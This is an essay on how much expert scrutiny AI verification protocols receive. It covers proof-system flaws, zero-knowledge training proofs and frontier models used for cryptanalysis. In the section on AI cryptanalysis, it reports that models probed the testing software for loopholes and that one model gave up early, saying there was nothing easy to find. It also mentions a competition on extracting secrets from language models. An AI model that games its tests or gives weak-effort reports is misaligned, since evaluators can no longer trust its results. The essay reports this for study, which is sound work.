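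Requirements can also become outdated or turn out to be wrong. Bernstein complains that NIST made SHA-3 aim for a uselessly high level of security against one type of attack, which made it slower and delayed its adoption. The organiser of an AI verification competition might require a number format that chipmakers abandon before the second round ends. The organiser could reduce this risk by recommending the winner for only a few years and requiring new analysis before any use with other chips or much larger models.

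### A track at an existing event

A smaller option is to add a track to an event that already attracts suitable researchers. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) hosts competitions. In one held in 2024, teams built defences to stop a language model from revealing a secret, then attacked each other's defences, and every defence failed at least once. The recomputation competition has a similar structure and would suit the same researchers.

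ZKProof, an initiative of academics and companies that works on standards for zero-knowledge proofs, would be a better host than SaTML for a competition about proofs of inference because it has the cryptographers that SaTML may lack. However, its workshops and reference documents are not designed to eliminate entries. Neither community specialises in chips or network taps, so a track at either event would have to leave those out.

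A conference track would be cheaper to run and would give entrants a deadline, an audience and probably a publication, but it would provide much less analysis. If 40 people each spent 50 hours on it, they would supply 2,000 hours, or 500 for each of four entries. Analysts would have a 22% chance of finding a flaw that takes 2,000 hours on average. Repeating the track for four years with the same entries would raise this to 63%, if people came back to attack designs that were no longer new.

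The track would be most useful as a trial. The organiser could test the script, see how long a newcomer takes to understand an entry, and count the teams that take part without a promise of adoption. If only three or four teams entered, a full competition would have hardly any entries to eliminate, and the sponsor could instead spend the money examining those designs.

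## How much scrutiny can a protocol inherit from standard components?

Designers can also give experts less to examine by building a protocol from parts that cryptanalysts already study for other reasons. Only the new parts then need separate study.

A zero-knowledge proof of a training step is a good test case because it combines old parts with new ones. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a detailed design for one in June 2026. They have not built it and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. In their design, the trainer first commits to the model's architecture, the training data and the starting weights. At each training step, the trainer's chips hash six arrays of numbers per layer, and a tap hashes the traffic between servers. Once this record is fixed, the auditor reveals a secret seed that selects which steps and numbers to check. The trainer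 re-runs those steps and proves that the selected numbers match the hashes and follow from the declared arithmetic.

| Layer | What the design uses | Does existing scrutiny carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash function | Poseidon for the model's numbers, SHA-256 for network traffic | Nearly all of it |
| Proof system | RISC Zero, an existing product | Much of it, for the features others use |
| Translation into arithmetic | New circuits for the chip's calculations | Little |
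| Sampling rule | Random checks from a committed seed | The statistics, but not the thresholds |
| Numerical tolerance | None, since re-runs must match exactly | Almost none |
| Link to the physical chip | A network tap | Only for the tap's hash |

### Ethereum's return to standard hashes

Scrutiny of a hash function carries over well because the function does the same job whatever the data. SHA-256 has had about 25 years of public analysis, and network hardware computes it quickly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still chose a different hash function, Poseidon, for the model's numbers, because one Poseidon call takes about 75 equations in their proof, compared with 7,500 for SHA-256.

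Ethereum's researchers had preferred Poseidon for the same reason. But on 13 August 2026, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation announced that the foundation would replace Poseidon with SHA or BLAKE in its plans for Ethereum's base layer. It switched because proof systems had become fast enough to handle ordinary hashes. No practical break of the recommended Poseidon parameters forced the change, and Le (2026) writes in *Ethereum Drops Poseidon From Future Post-Quantum Design* that Drake reported no break. According to *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*, Drake thinks researchers should have been adapting the proofs to the hashes all along.

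Proof systems that do arithmetic modulo a large prime use a number of that size to store each bit of a standard hash, which wastes most of the space. Binius, by Benjamin Diamond and Jim Posen, uses arithmetic in which a number can be a single bit. a16z crypto's *Boosting Lasso+Jolt through faster commitments* predicted that Diamond and Posen's method would eventually prove over 5,000 calls of Keccak, the function behind SHA-3, per second on one processor thread.

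*Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) reports proving about 30,000 Keccak, 42,000 SHA-256 or 82,000 BLAKE3 calls per second on one core of an Apple M4 Max, and more than 660,000 BLAKE3 calls per second on ten cores. Vitalik Buterin had estimated that 200,000 hashes per second would be enough for a quantum-resistant Ethereum. The paper also reports that Flock is more than nine times as fast as Binius64, a later version of Binius, on SHA-256, while Rothblum gives a figure of 8.4 times in a blog post.

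Even at these speeds, proving a hash takes up to 250 times as long as computing it, and the gap would be larger if the comparison included Apple's dedicated hashing instructions. Flock can only prove many copies of one fixed circuit, and Rothblum advises against using it in production. Drake's figure of about a million hashes per second on a laptop is higher than any in the Flock paper. The field is moving quickly, and *BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) reports a system 4.2 times faster than Flock at proving the SHA-256 hash of a short message.

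Faster proofs could help AI verification too. To check one entry in a large matrix product, the proof needs a row and a column of 16,384 numbers each. Hashing them with SHA-256 takes at least 1,024 calls. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, that adds 7.7 million equations, compared with 1.5 million for the arithmetic. Their published budget seems to leave out most of this hashing, whichever hash they use. At the speed Flock reaches for BLAKE3 on ten cores, proving the hashing for all 4,605 entries they would check in one matrix product would take about seven seconds. A later version of the design could therefore use a standard hash throughout, if somebody can safely combine a proof system for bits with one for the model's arithmetic.

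Age alone is a poor guide to how much a hash has been studied. BLAKE3 dates from 2020, a year after Poseidon, but it descends from BLAKE, a finalist in the SHA-3 competition, so much of the analysis of BLAKE is relevant to it.

A protocol can also lose inherited scrutiny. The Ethereum Foundation paid for much of the recent work on Poseidon and now has less reason to continue. Other blockchain systems still use Poseidon, so the work won't stop entirely, but if a treaty required Poseidon, its parties might have to start paying for analysis themselves. The treaty should therefore let them replace the hash. Buterin made a similar argument in February 2026 against building Poseidon permanently into Ethereum, because every new program for running Ethereum would have to support the old version even if the network later switched to another.

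### A proof system that others already use

RISC Zero is a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which proves that a program ran correctly on given data. Blockchain companies rely on zkVMs and pay people to find their flaws. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) describes a tool that runs the same program on several zkVMs and compares the results with a reference simulator. The tool covers RISC Zero, so an AI verification protocol built on RISC Zero would benefit from the tool's findings at no cost.

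This testing covers ordinary programs, however, and the training proof adds its own circuits for the chip's arithmetic. A tool that tests ordinary programs would never run the circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, yet Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this circuit accounts for over 99% of the equations.

Scrutiny of one version of a component may not apply to the next. Vulners' *PT-2026-32612* (2026) describes a high-severity soundness flaw that affects version 6 of SP1, another zkVM, but not version 5. States will need somebody to check each update they accept, and will miss repairs if they refuse updates.

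### Translating a neural network into equations

Earlier zero-knowledge systems for AI replaced the chip's floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers, so they proved a slightly different computation from the one that ran. The new design uses equations that describe how the chip rounds each result. The IEEE 754 public standard defines how to round a single multiplication or addition, and specialists know it well. But a chip adds thousands of numbers in an order its maker chose, and a different order can give a different total. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips use different orders, so each currently needs its own hand-built circuit.

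Nobody has yet produced such a proof for the backward pass of a full language model, the part of a training step that computes how to change the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call producing one their riskiest milestone.

Missing equations, like the one behind the flaw in Zcash's Orchard pool, also occur in zkVMs. Veridise (2026) audited Airbender, a zkVM from the blockchain company ZKsync, and found that a missing line of code left some arithmetic rules unenforced. Analysts of the training proof would have to look for such omissions in circuits that nobody else uses.

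### What random checks can miss

The mathematics of sampling is old and reliable. If 1% of the entries in an array are wrong, a check of 4,605 random entries has about a 10^−20 chance of missing all of them. If only 0.01% are wrong, the same check misses all of them 63% of the time. Somebody who understands model training still has to work out what a cheater could achieve by falsifying only 0.01% of the entries.

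Sampling whole steps leaves a larger gap. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their main security figure on 1,000 checked steps. In a run of 100,000 steps, this check would miss a single false step 99% of the time. They acknowledge this limit, but how much it matters depends on what a cheater can do in one step. A cheater might swap in weights from a model trained elsewhere, then train honestly from there. A sudden change in network traffic or in the model's error might reveal the swap, but a statistician can't tell whether it would without knowing how training behaves and what the auditor can see.

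### Exact matches and faulty chips

The design requires re-runs to match exactly, which avoids the problem of numerical tolerance. In tests with a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips, the settings that make exact matches possible slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%.

Even with these settings, chips occasionally corrupt a number without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such corruptions in a training run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. If the corruptions were spread evenly across 100,000 steps and the auditor checked 1,000 steps in full, between one and ten of the checked steps would contain one. An honest trainer that re-ran those steps would get results that did not match its own hashes.

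The auditor would have to excuse some mismatches, so a cheater could try to pass off false results as hardware faults. Data-centre operators have measured how often these faults occur, but they were not dealing with anyone faking faults.

### Matching the record to the machine

Existing work on hashes doesn't help with two problems in this design. First, a hash can't show that the tap captured all the traffic, and the tap captures traffic between servers but not between chips inside the same server. Second, the auditor must match the captured traffic to the model's numbers, which is difficult because NVIDIA's communication software arranges the bytes differently under different settings and NVIDIA does not publish a stable format.

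A rough calculation shows how much inherited scrutiny might help. Suppose the six layers are equally likely to contain a flaw, and the whole design has a 50% chance of containing at least one. If earlier scrutiny had removed every flaw from the hash function and the proof system, that chance would drop to 37%. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the new layers are more likely to contain flaws than the old ones.

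### Sound parts, wrongly joined

Designers can also introduce a flaw when they combine sound components. *Unfaithful Claims* (March 2026), by the security firm OtterSec, reports the same error in six zkVMs and related proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64.

These systems use the Fiat–Shamir method, in which a hash replaces a live verifier's random questions. The hash should cover the transcript, which is the record of everything the prover has claimed or committed to so far. In all six systems, the transcript left out some value that later checks depended on. A cheating prover could work out the questions first and then choose the missing value to make a false claim pass. OtterSec showed that such a prover could get a proof of a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem accepted.

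The attack did not require breaking the hash function. Each repair took a line or two of code, and four of the six teams fixed the flaw within a week of hearing about it. OtterSec thinks the error keeps recurring partly because academic papers describe the version with a live verifier and leave programmers to work out the transcript. The programmers of each software layer may then assume that another layer has added the missing value. As with the Orchard flaw, tests with honest provers rarely catch the mistake.

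Binius64 was one of the proof systems that made standard hashes practical. A designer who chose it shortly before its repair in December 2025, to replace Poseidon with SHA-256, would have gotten a better-studied hash but also a proof system that accepted false claims.

Developers can also misconfigure a standard component. Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency service FoomCash lost $2.26 million because its copy of Groth16, a widely used proof system, had two settings with the same value. Its verifier therefore accepted forged withdrawals.

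The training proof also has many joins between components. For example, a number sent between servers is covered by both the trainer's Poseidon hash and the tap's SHA-256 hash, and the proof must show that it is the same number in both. The privacy analysis by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues covers only proofs made one after another in a single audit. Two states that monitored dozens of data centres would probably run many audits at once, and somebody would have to check that this was safe.

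### What machine-checked proofs can take over

Machine-checked proofs, like those in the Ethereum Foundation's August 2026 contest, can save experts some time. Experts still have to read the definitions and the final statement, but they don't have to check the reasoning in between. This would be especially useful to rival states, because each could run the checker on its own computers.

The arithmetic circuits are a good candidate for formal proof. A designer could try to prove that a circuit accepts only results that follow the stated rounding rules, and a missing equation would make the proof fail. In the six-layer example, removing all flaws from the translation layer as well would lower the chance of a flaw from 37% to 29%. In the earlier model of flaw discovery, analysts would need about 700 hours of unsuccessful attacks to justify the same drop.

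A machine-checked proof gives no assurance about code outside its scope. In *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)*, Singh (2026) describes spending a day reading the transcript code that accompanied a formally verified circuit in an Ethereum project. He reports three flaws, all since repaired. The most serious arose because the code padded short inputs with zeros. A claim and the same claim with an extra zero therefore led to the same questions, so a proof of one could pass as a proof of the other. This is Singh's own account, and he sells audits, but he links each flaw to a public report and a code change.

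The designers could extend the machine-checked proof to the transcript code, but it would still rest on the assumptions that an H100 adds numbers in the stated order and that the tap monitors every cable. Engineers have to test those assumptions on the equipment.

### Shared flaws and slow proofs

A flaw in a common component can affect many systems. Vulners' *EUVD-2026-36119* (2026) describes a flaw in Plonky3, a toolkit for building proof systems. The flaw let a prover create different transcripts with the same challenges. Another Plonky3 flaw affected SP1, which depends on the toolkit, according to Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security*.

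In the earlier race, public analysts working 1,000 hours a year had a 20% chance of finding a flaw before a rival working 4,000. If five AI verification protocols shared the flawed component, and each protocol's analysts contributed 1,000 hours a year to a joint search, that chance would rise to 56%. But a rival that found the flaw first could cheat on all five protocols.

A verifier could reduce this risk by requiring proofs from two different systems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a typical set of checks for a $100 million training run would cost about $326,000, so a second set might add another third of a percent to the cost of the run, plus the cost of building the arithmetic circuits again. Both systems could still have the same flaw, because OtterSec's findings show that separate teams can make the same mistake.

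Standard proof systems are also slow. Rothblum estimates that proving a computation in a general-purpose zkVM takes 10,000 to a million times as much work as running it, so the training proof has to rely on sampling. The $326,000 budget covers only ten full steps, along with thousands of smaller checks. At about $14,000 per full step, checking 1,000 steps would cost $14 million, and checking all 100,000 would cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times as much as the training run. A faster proof system would let the auditor check more steps for the same money, but the fastest systems are among the newest, so fewer people have tried to break them.

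## Has AI cryptanalysis ended the shortage of experts?

Designers who can't find enough people to attack a new protocol may be able to use AI models instead. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) estimates that each took about $100,000 of computing at the prices it charges customers.

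### HAWK

HAWK was one of the nine candidates left in NIST's search for quantum-resistant signatures, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). By Anthropic's count, it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. HAWK relies on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its public key describes a simple grid in disguise, and anyone who can undo the disguise can forge signatures.

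Experts already knew what kind of discovery would weaken HAWK. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that an attacker who knew a certain hidden symmetry of the grid could halve HAWK's security, measured in bits, but nobody knew of such a symmetry. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, quotes a May 2026 report in which NIST encouraged more work on this part of the design.

Mythos found a suitable symmetry. The attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and check. The operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to mathematical software and published papers. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it, and they agreed that it worked after exchanging messages. Straznickas and Weis (2026), the Anthropic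 researchers who wrote up the attack, show how to recover the symmetry from the public key, and then the secret key from the symmetry.

| Version of HAWK | Estimated cost of best attack before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small challenge version | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The first row uses a different measure from the others. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that the row's two figures do not appear together in the technical paper, which gives 2^62 and 2^38 by one measure and 2^74 and 2^52 by another. Depending on the measure, the computation needed to attack the small version fell by a factor of between 4 million and 67 million. Anthropic's program recovered HAWK-256 keys within hours on a single server.

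The larger versions are still impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK. *Beyond LWE* (2026) notes that the attack does not apply to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising. HAWK's designers could have restored its security by roughly doubling the key size, but people wanted HAWK because it was efficient. Anthropic had told the designers about the attack in June, and they helped verify it. The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after publication, and NIST has marked it as withdrawn, according to Encryption Consulting.

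Specialists were studying HAWK closely. Saarinen says that the HAWK team already knew most of the attack's components, and another group had published a related shortcut at a conference earlier in 2026. If specialists can still miss a combination of known tools, they have probably missed more in protocols that hardly anybody studies.

### Seven rounds of AES

The attack that Mythos improved dates from 2013 and works on seven of the ten rounds of AES with a 128-bit key. It requires guessing nine bytes of the key. Mythos devised a fingerprint of the data that stays the same whatever the value of one of those bytes, so the attacker no longer has to try that byte's 256 possible values. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but further optimisation cut the running time from 2^99 steps to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, making the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

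The gain is smaller once the required data is included. An attacker must still get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, far more than is possible. A variant that balances data against time has a complexity of 2^96.3 instead of 2^99, which is about six times lower. The attack does not extend to the full ten rounds. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms* accepted the result as real but did not think a human could have published it.

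Mythos did not seriously try at first, and reported that there was nothing easy to find. The operator had to send several short encouraging messages, none with technical content. *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost* (2026) suggests that models give up early because they don't believe they can succeed. A sponsor whose model reports that a protocol is sound should therefore check how hard the model looked. The logs make this easier to check than it would be with a human team.

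### A benchmark built from losing entries

Anthropic chose to publish these two successes, so they don't show how often such searches work. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) provides more systematic evidence from 191 tasks, most of them based on losing entries from four NIST competitions. A practical attack was already public for 49 of the schemes. For nearly all of the other 142, Fluri and colleagues found no published practical attack.

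Each task is a game. The model reads the scheme's code in a sandbox, while a separate program holds the secret key and answers only permitted queries. The model has two hours to write an attack script. The testing software then runs the script against fresh secrets, so nobody has to understand the attack to see whether it works. In games that a guesser would win half the time, the script must win at least 17 of 20 trials, which happens by luck about 0.1% of the time.

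The table shows how many schemes each model broke in at least one of two attempts. The counts for full-strength schemes come from published percentages, and the last column also includes deliberately weakened versions.

| Model | Already broken schemes (of 49) | Other schemes, full strength | Other schemes, any strength (of 142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 12 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 10 | 31 |
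| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 9 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 8 | 37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 6 | 24 |

The models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in the first group, but they may have reproduced some of the published attacks from their training data, so the full-strength results for the other schemes are more interesting. Between them, the models broke 14 of those schemes, ten of them through bugs in the sample code. In two more, LIMA and DAGS, the specification left out something that mattered for security. Only the remaining two, SpoC and KINDI, had a flaw in the design itself.

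Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently found an attack that recovers the secret key from one version of SpoC, an entry in NIST's lightweight cryptography competition. SpoC keeps an internal state that starts from the key, and scrambles this state as it works. This version skips the first scramble if both the message and its accompanying data are empty. An attacker who requests the encryption of one empty message and one short message can work out the whole state, then run the scrambling backwards to get the key. Both models used these same two requests. Earlier published attacks only worked on weakened versions or needed large amounts of data against a smaller version.

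KINDI lets two parties agree on a secret key. Schemes of this kind usually re-encrypt each decrypted result to catch tampering. KINDI's designers left this step out to save time and published a proof that it was unnecessary. The proof assumed that only one ciphertext could lead to any given key, but Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts can lead to the same key. Mythos 5 recovered the secret key by sending altered ciphertexts and observing how the scheme responded.

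As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before. The flaws are good evidence that simple mistakes can remain in a design after experts lose interest in it. A designer could have found SpoC's flaw by working through the case of an empty message, and KINDI's was in a proof that anyone could read.

However, five models made two attempts each at about 135 full-strength schemes, roughly 1,350 runs in total, and found only two design flaws. The remaining schemes may resist every practical attack, or the models may not have been good enough to break them. When Mythos 5 had sixteen hours per task instead of two, its score on already broken schemes rose from 42 to 47. It also broke nine more full-strength schemes, but mostly by exploiting coding errors.

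Many of the flaws that all five models found resemble known problems in proof systems. In several schemes, two different messages produced the same authentication tag because the tag did not cover the message's length. In the transcript errors that OtterSec and Singh found in proof systems, a hash also failed to distinguish inputs that should have counted as different. Models would therefore probably be good at catching such errors in AI verification protocols.

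The models did worse when an attack needed a new idea. The best attack on AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, was published in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. It can recover a secret from 11 samples. Two models recovered a secret from 25 samples using simpler mathematics, but none succeeded with 15 or fewer. No model reinvented the new method central to the published attack.

### Who checks the attacks?

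Mythos took about a week to find and refine the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Nobody can run an attack of 2^89 steps, so they had to check the argument itself. Neither was an expert in cryptography, which presumably slowed them down. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can generate a HAWK-256 key and see whether the attack program recovers it.

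In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considers the HAWK attack important and the AES attack a small step. The HAWK attack worries him because it needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. He thinks too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, so AI models have plenty left to find there.

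Green also writes, "Verifiability is now the bottleneck." In his experience, models are much better at producing results that look real than results that are real. Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning the subject, checking the AES attack and preparing the paper. At the earlier rates of $100 and $300 an hour, 300 hours would cost $30,000 to $90,000, so checking one attack could cost nearly as much as finding it. A sponsor would also have to pay to check claims that turn out to be wrong.

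AI models can do some of this checking. In June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) proposed a much faster attack on HAWK that depended on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen tested part of the attack with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 over two days, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. That part succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at a very small size, and in none of 51 trials at twice that size. Ten days after publishing, Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that one of the assumptions was wrong. But Saarinen is a professional cryptographer and steered the models throughout, so this check still took an expert's time.

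Saarinen also argues that anyone who publishes an AI-generated attack should supply a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target. Green notes that even with a proof, experts often still have to check the theorem itself.

### What a model could attack in AI verification

None of these accounts describes a frontier model run against an AI verification protocol, and *CryptanalysisBench* includes no such task. The nearest case is Hornby's AI-assisted discovery of the soundness flaw in Zcash's Orchard pool. Some of the people who could run such a test already know the field. Nicholas Carlini, for example, co-wrote both the AES paper and *CryptanalysisBench* and was on the AViD workshop's list of speakers.

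Models should be most useful against protocols where a program can check whether an attack worked. The recomputation competition sketched earlier has this property, because a script runs the attacker's sender and receiver and decides the result. A model could try thousands of variations overnight without taking up anyone's time. Fewer attacks should also be as hard to check as the AES attack, because a cheating prover needs an attack that actually runs.

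The script would need careful design, however. Fluri and colleagues used an AI model to help them weaken schemes for the easier tasks, which sometimes introduced mistakes. Each model they tested won eight or nine tasks by exploiting such a mistake. When a full-strength scheme looked secure, most models spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the testing software. In a test of recomputation, a model might likewise find a way to pass its message from the sender to the receiver without using the outputs. Somebody would have to check what each successful attack had exploited, but this should take hours rather than a month.

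Network taps, power sensors and sealed chips are harder for AI models to test. A model could study a tap's circuit diagrams or design a training run that draws power like inference, but an engineer would then have to try the idea on real equipment. If a model suggested 50 attacks and each took an engineer two days to test, testing them all would take 100 working days. Simulations would be faster, but they cover only the physical effects that their programmers included. AI models may therefore do little to ease the shortage of hardware specialists, and could make it worse by giving them more ideas to test.

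### What the money buys

A $100,000 search costs more than the roughly $85,000 that cryptanalysts claimed from the 2025 Poseidon bounties. The same money would pay for 1,000 hours of human attack work at $100 an hour. In the earlier model, that much work has a 39% chance of finding a flaw that takes 2,000 hours to find on average. Nobody can calculate the equivalent chance for Mythos, because Anthropic has not published how many similar searches found nothing. If one search in five succeeded, each success would cost $500,000 on average, not counting the cost of checking it.

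Repeating a search helps only if the new run can find flaws the old one missed. Suppose a protocol has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and one run of a model would find it 40% of the time. If the runs are independent, five runs that find nothing lower the chance of a flaw to about 7%. But if every run finds the same 40% of flaws, the chance falls only to about 38%, however many runs the sponsor buys.

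The evidence on whether different models miss the same flaws is mixed. On the already broken schemes, the five models found largely the same weaknesses and differed mainly in whether they could turn them into working attacks. But a second attack on HAWK, which a post on NIST's forum attributes to GPT-5.6, used different mathematics from Anthropic's and gave a weaker result. Saarinen has models from different companies check each other's work, because they were trained differently. A sponsor could do the same, and could plant flaws to see which kinds each model misses.

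A failed attempt to break a scheme also becomes weaker evidence of its security as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the 49 already broken schemes, compared with 42 for Mythos 5. The same applies to unclaimed prizes. A research institute in the United Arab Emirates ran a contest to break small versions of McEliece, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes. The contest ended in May 2024 with some challenges unsolved. In August 2026 Saarinen presented solutions to five of them, using a method that came out of his experiments with AI. Three of the five took between three and seven minutes on a laptop. His attack works only for particular settings and does not threaten the standardised version, but anyone who had trusted those settings because nobody claimed the prizes would have been wrong.

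### Rivals and restricted models

A rival state can buy the same computing time. As with publishing a design, if AI speeds up both searches equally, the public's chance of finding a flaw first stays the same, but a flaw the rival finds first stays secret for less time. Designers benefit most if they run the models before anybody relies on the protocol. Green makes a similar point about the new quantum-resistant schemes, which AI models are learning to attack while the world is still choosing between them. States could always afford to hire cryptanalysts, but most AI verification projects could not, so cheaper cryptanalysis may help the public more.

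Whether AI has ended the shortage depends on who can use the best models. Green says he has neither Mythos nor $100,000 to spend. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work. They could use Mythos 5 only because they were collaborating with Anthropic. Such safeguards are meant to stop criminals, but they also stop a university team that wants to examine a verification protocol. Among the schemes without known practical attacks, GLM-5.2, the best model in the benchmark that anyone can download, broke 24 at some strength, compared with 61 for Mythos 5. Saarinen compares the restrictions to the US government's attempts to control cryptography in the 1990s and wants powerful open models for this work.

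Unequal access to the strongest models could be a serious problem for a treaty. If American companies controlled those models, Chinese officials would have to trust an examination they could not repeat, or rely on a weaker model of their own. A verifier that used a company's model over the internet would also be sending that company its questions and any flaws the model found.

The same companies would be among the provers. A developer that found a way to cheat a protocol meant to monitor its own data centres would have a reason to keep it secret, and could also withhold its best model from the people testing the protocol. Anthropic warned HAWK's designers and published its attack, which is some reassurance, but HAWK was not going to be used to monitor Anthropic. An agreement could require each developer to give independent examiners its strongest model, without the usual restrictions and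 on computers that the developer cannot monitor. The examiners would need their own secure facilities, because they would hold a powerful attack tool and a list of the protocol's unrepaired flaws.
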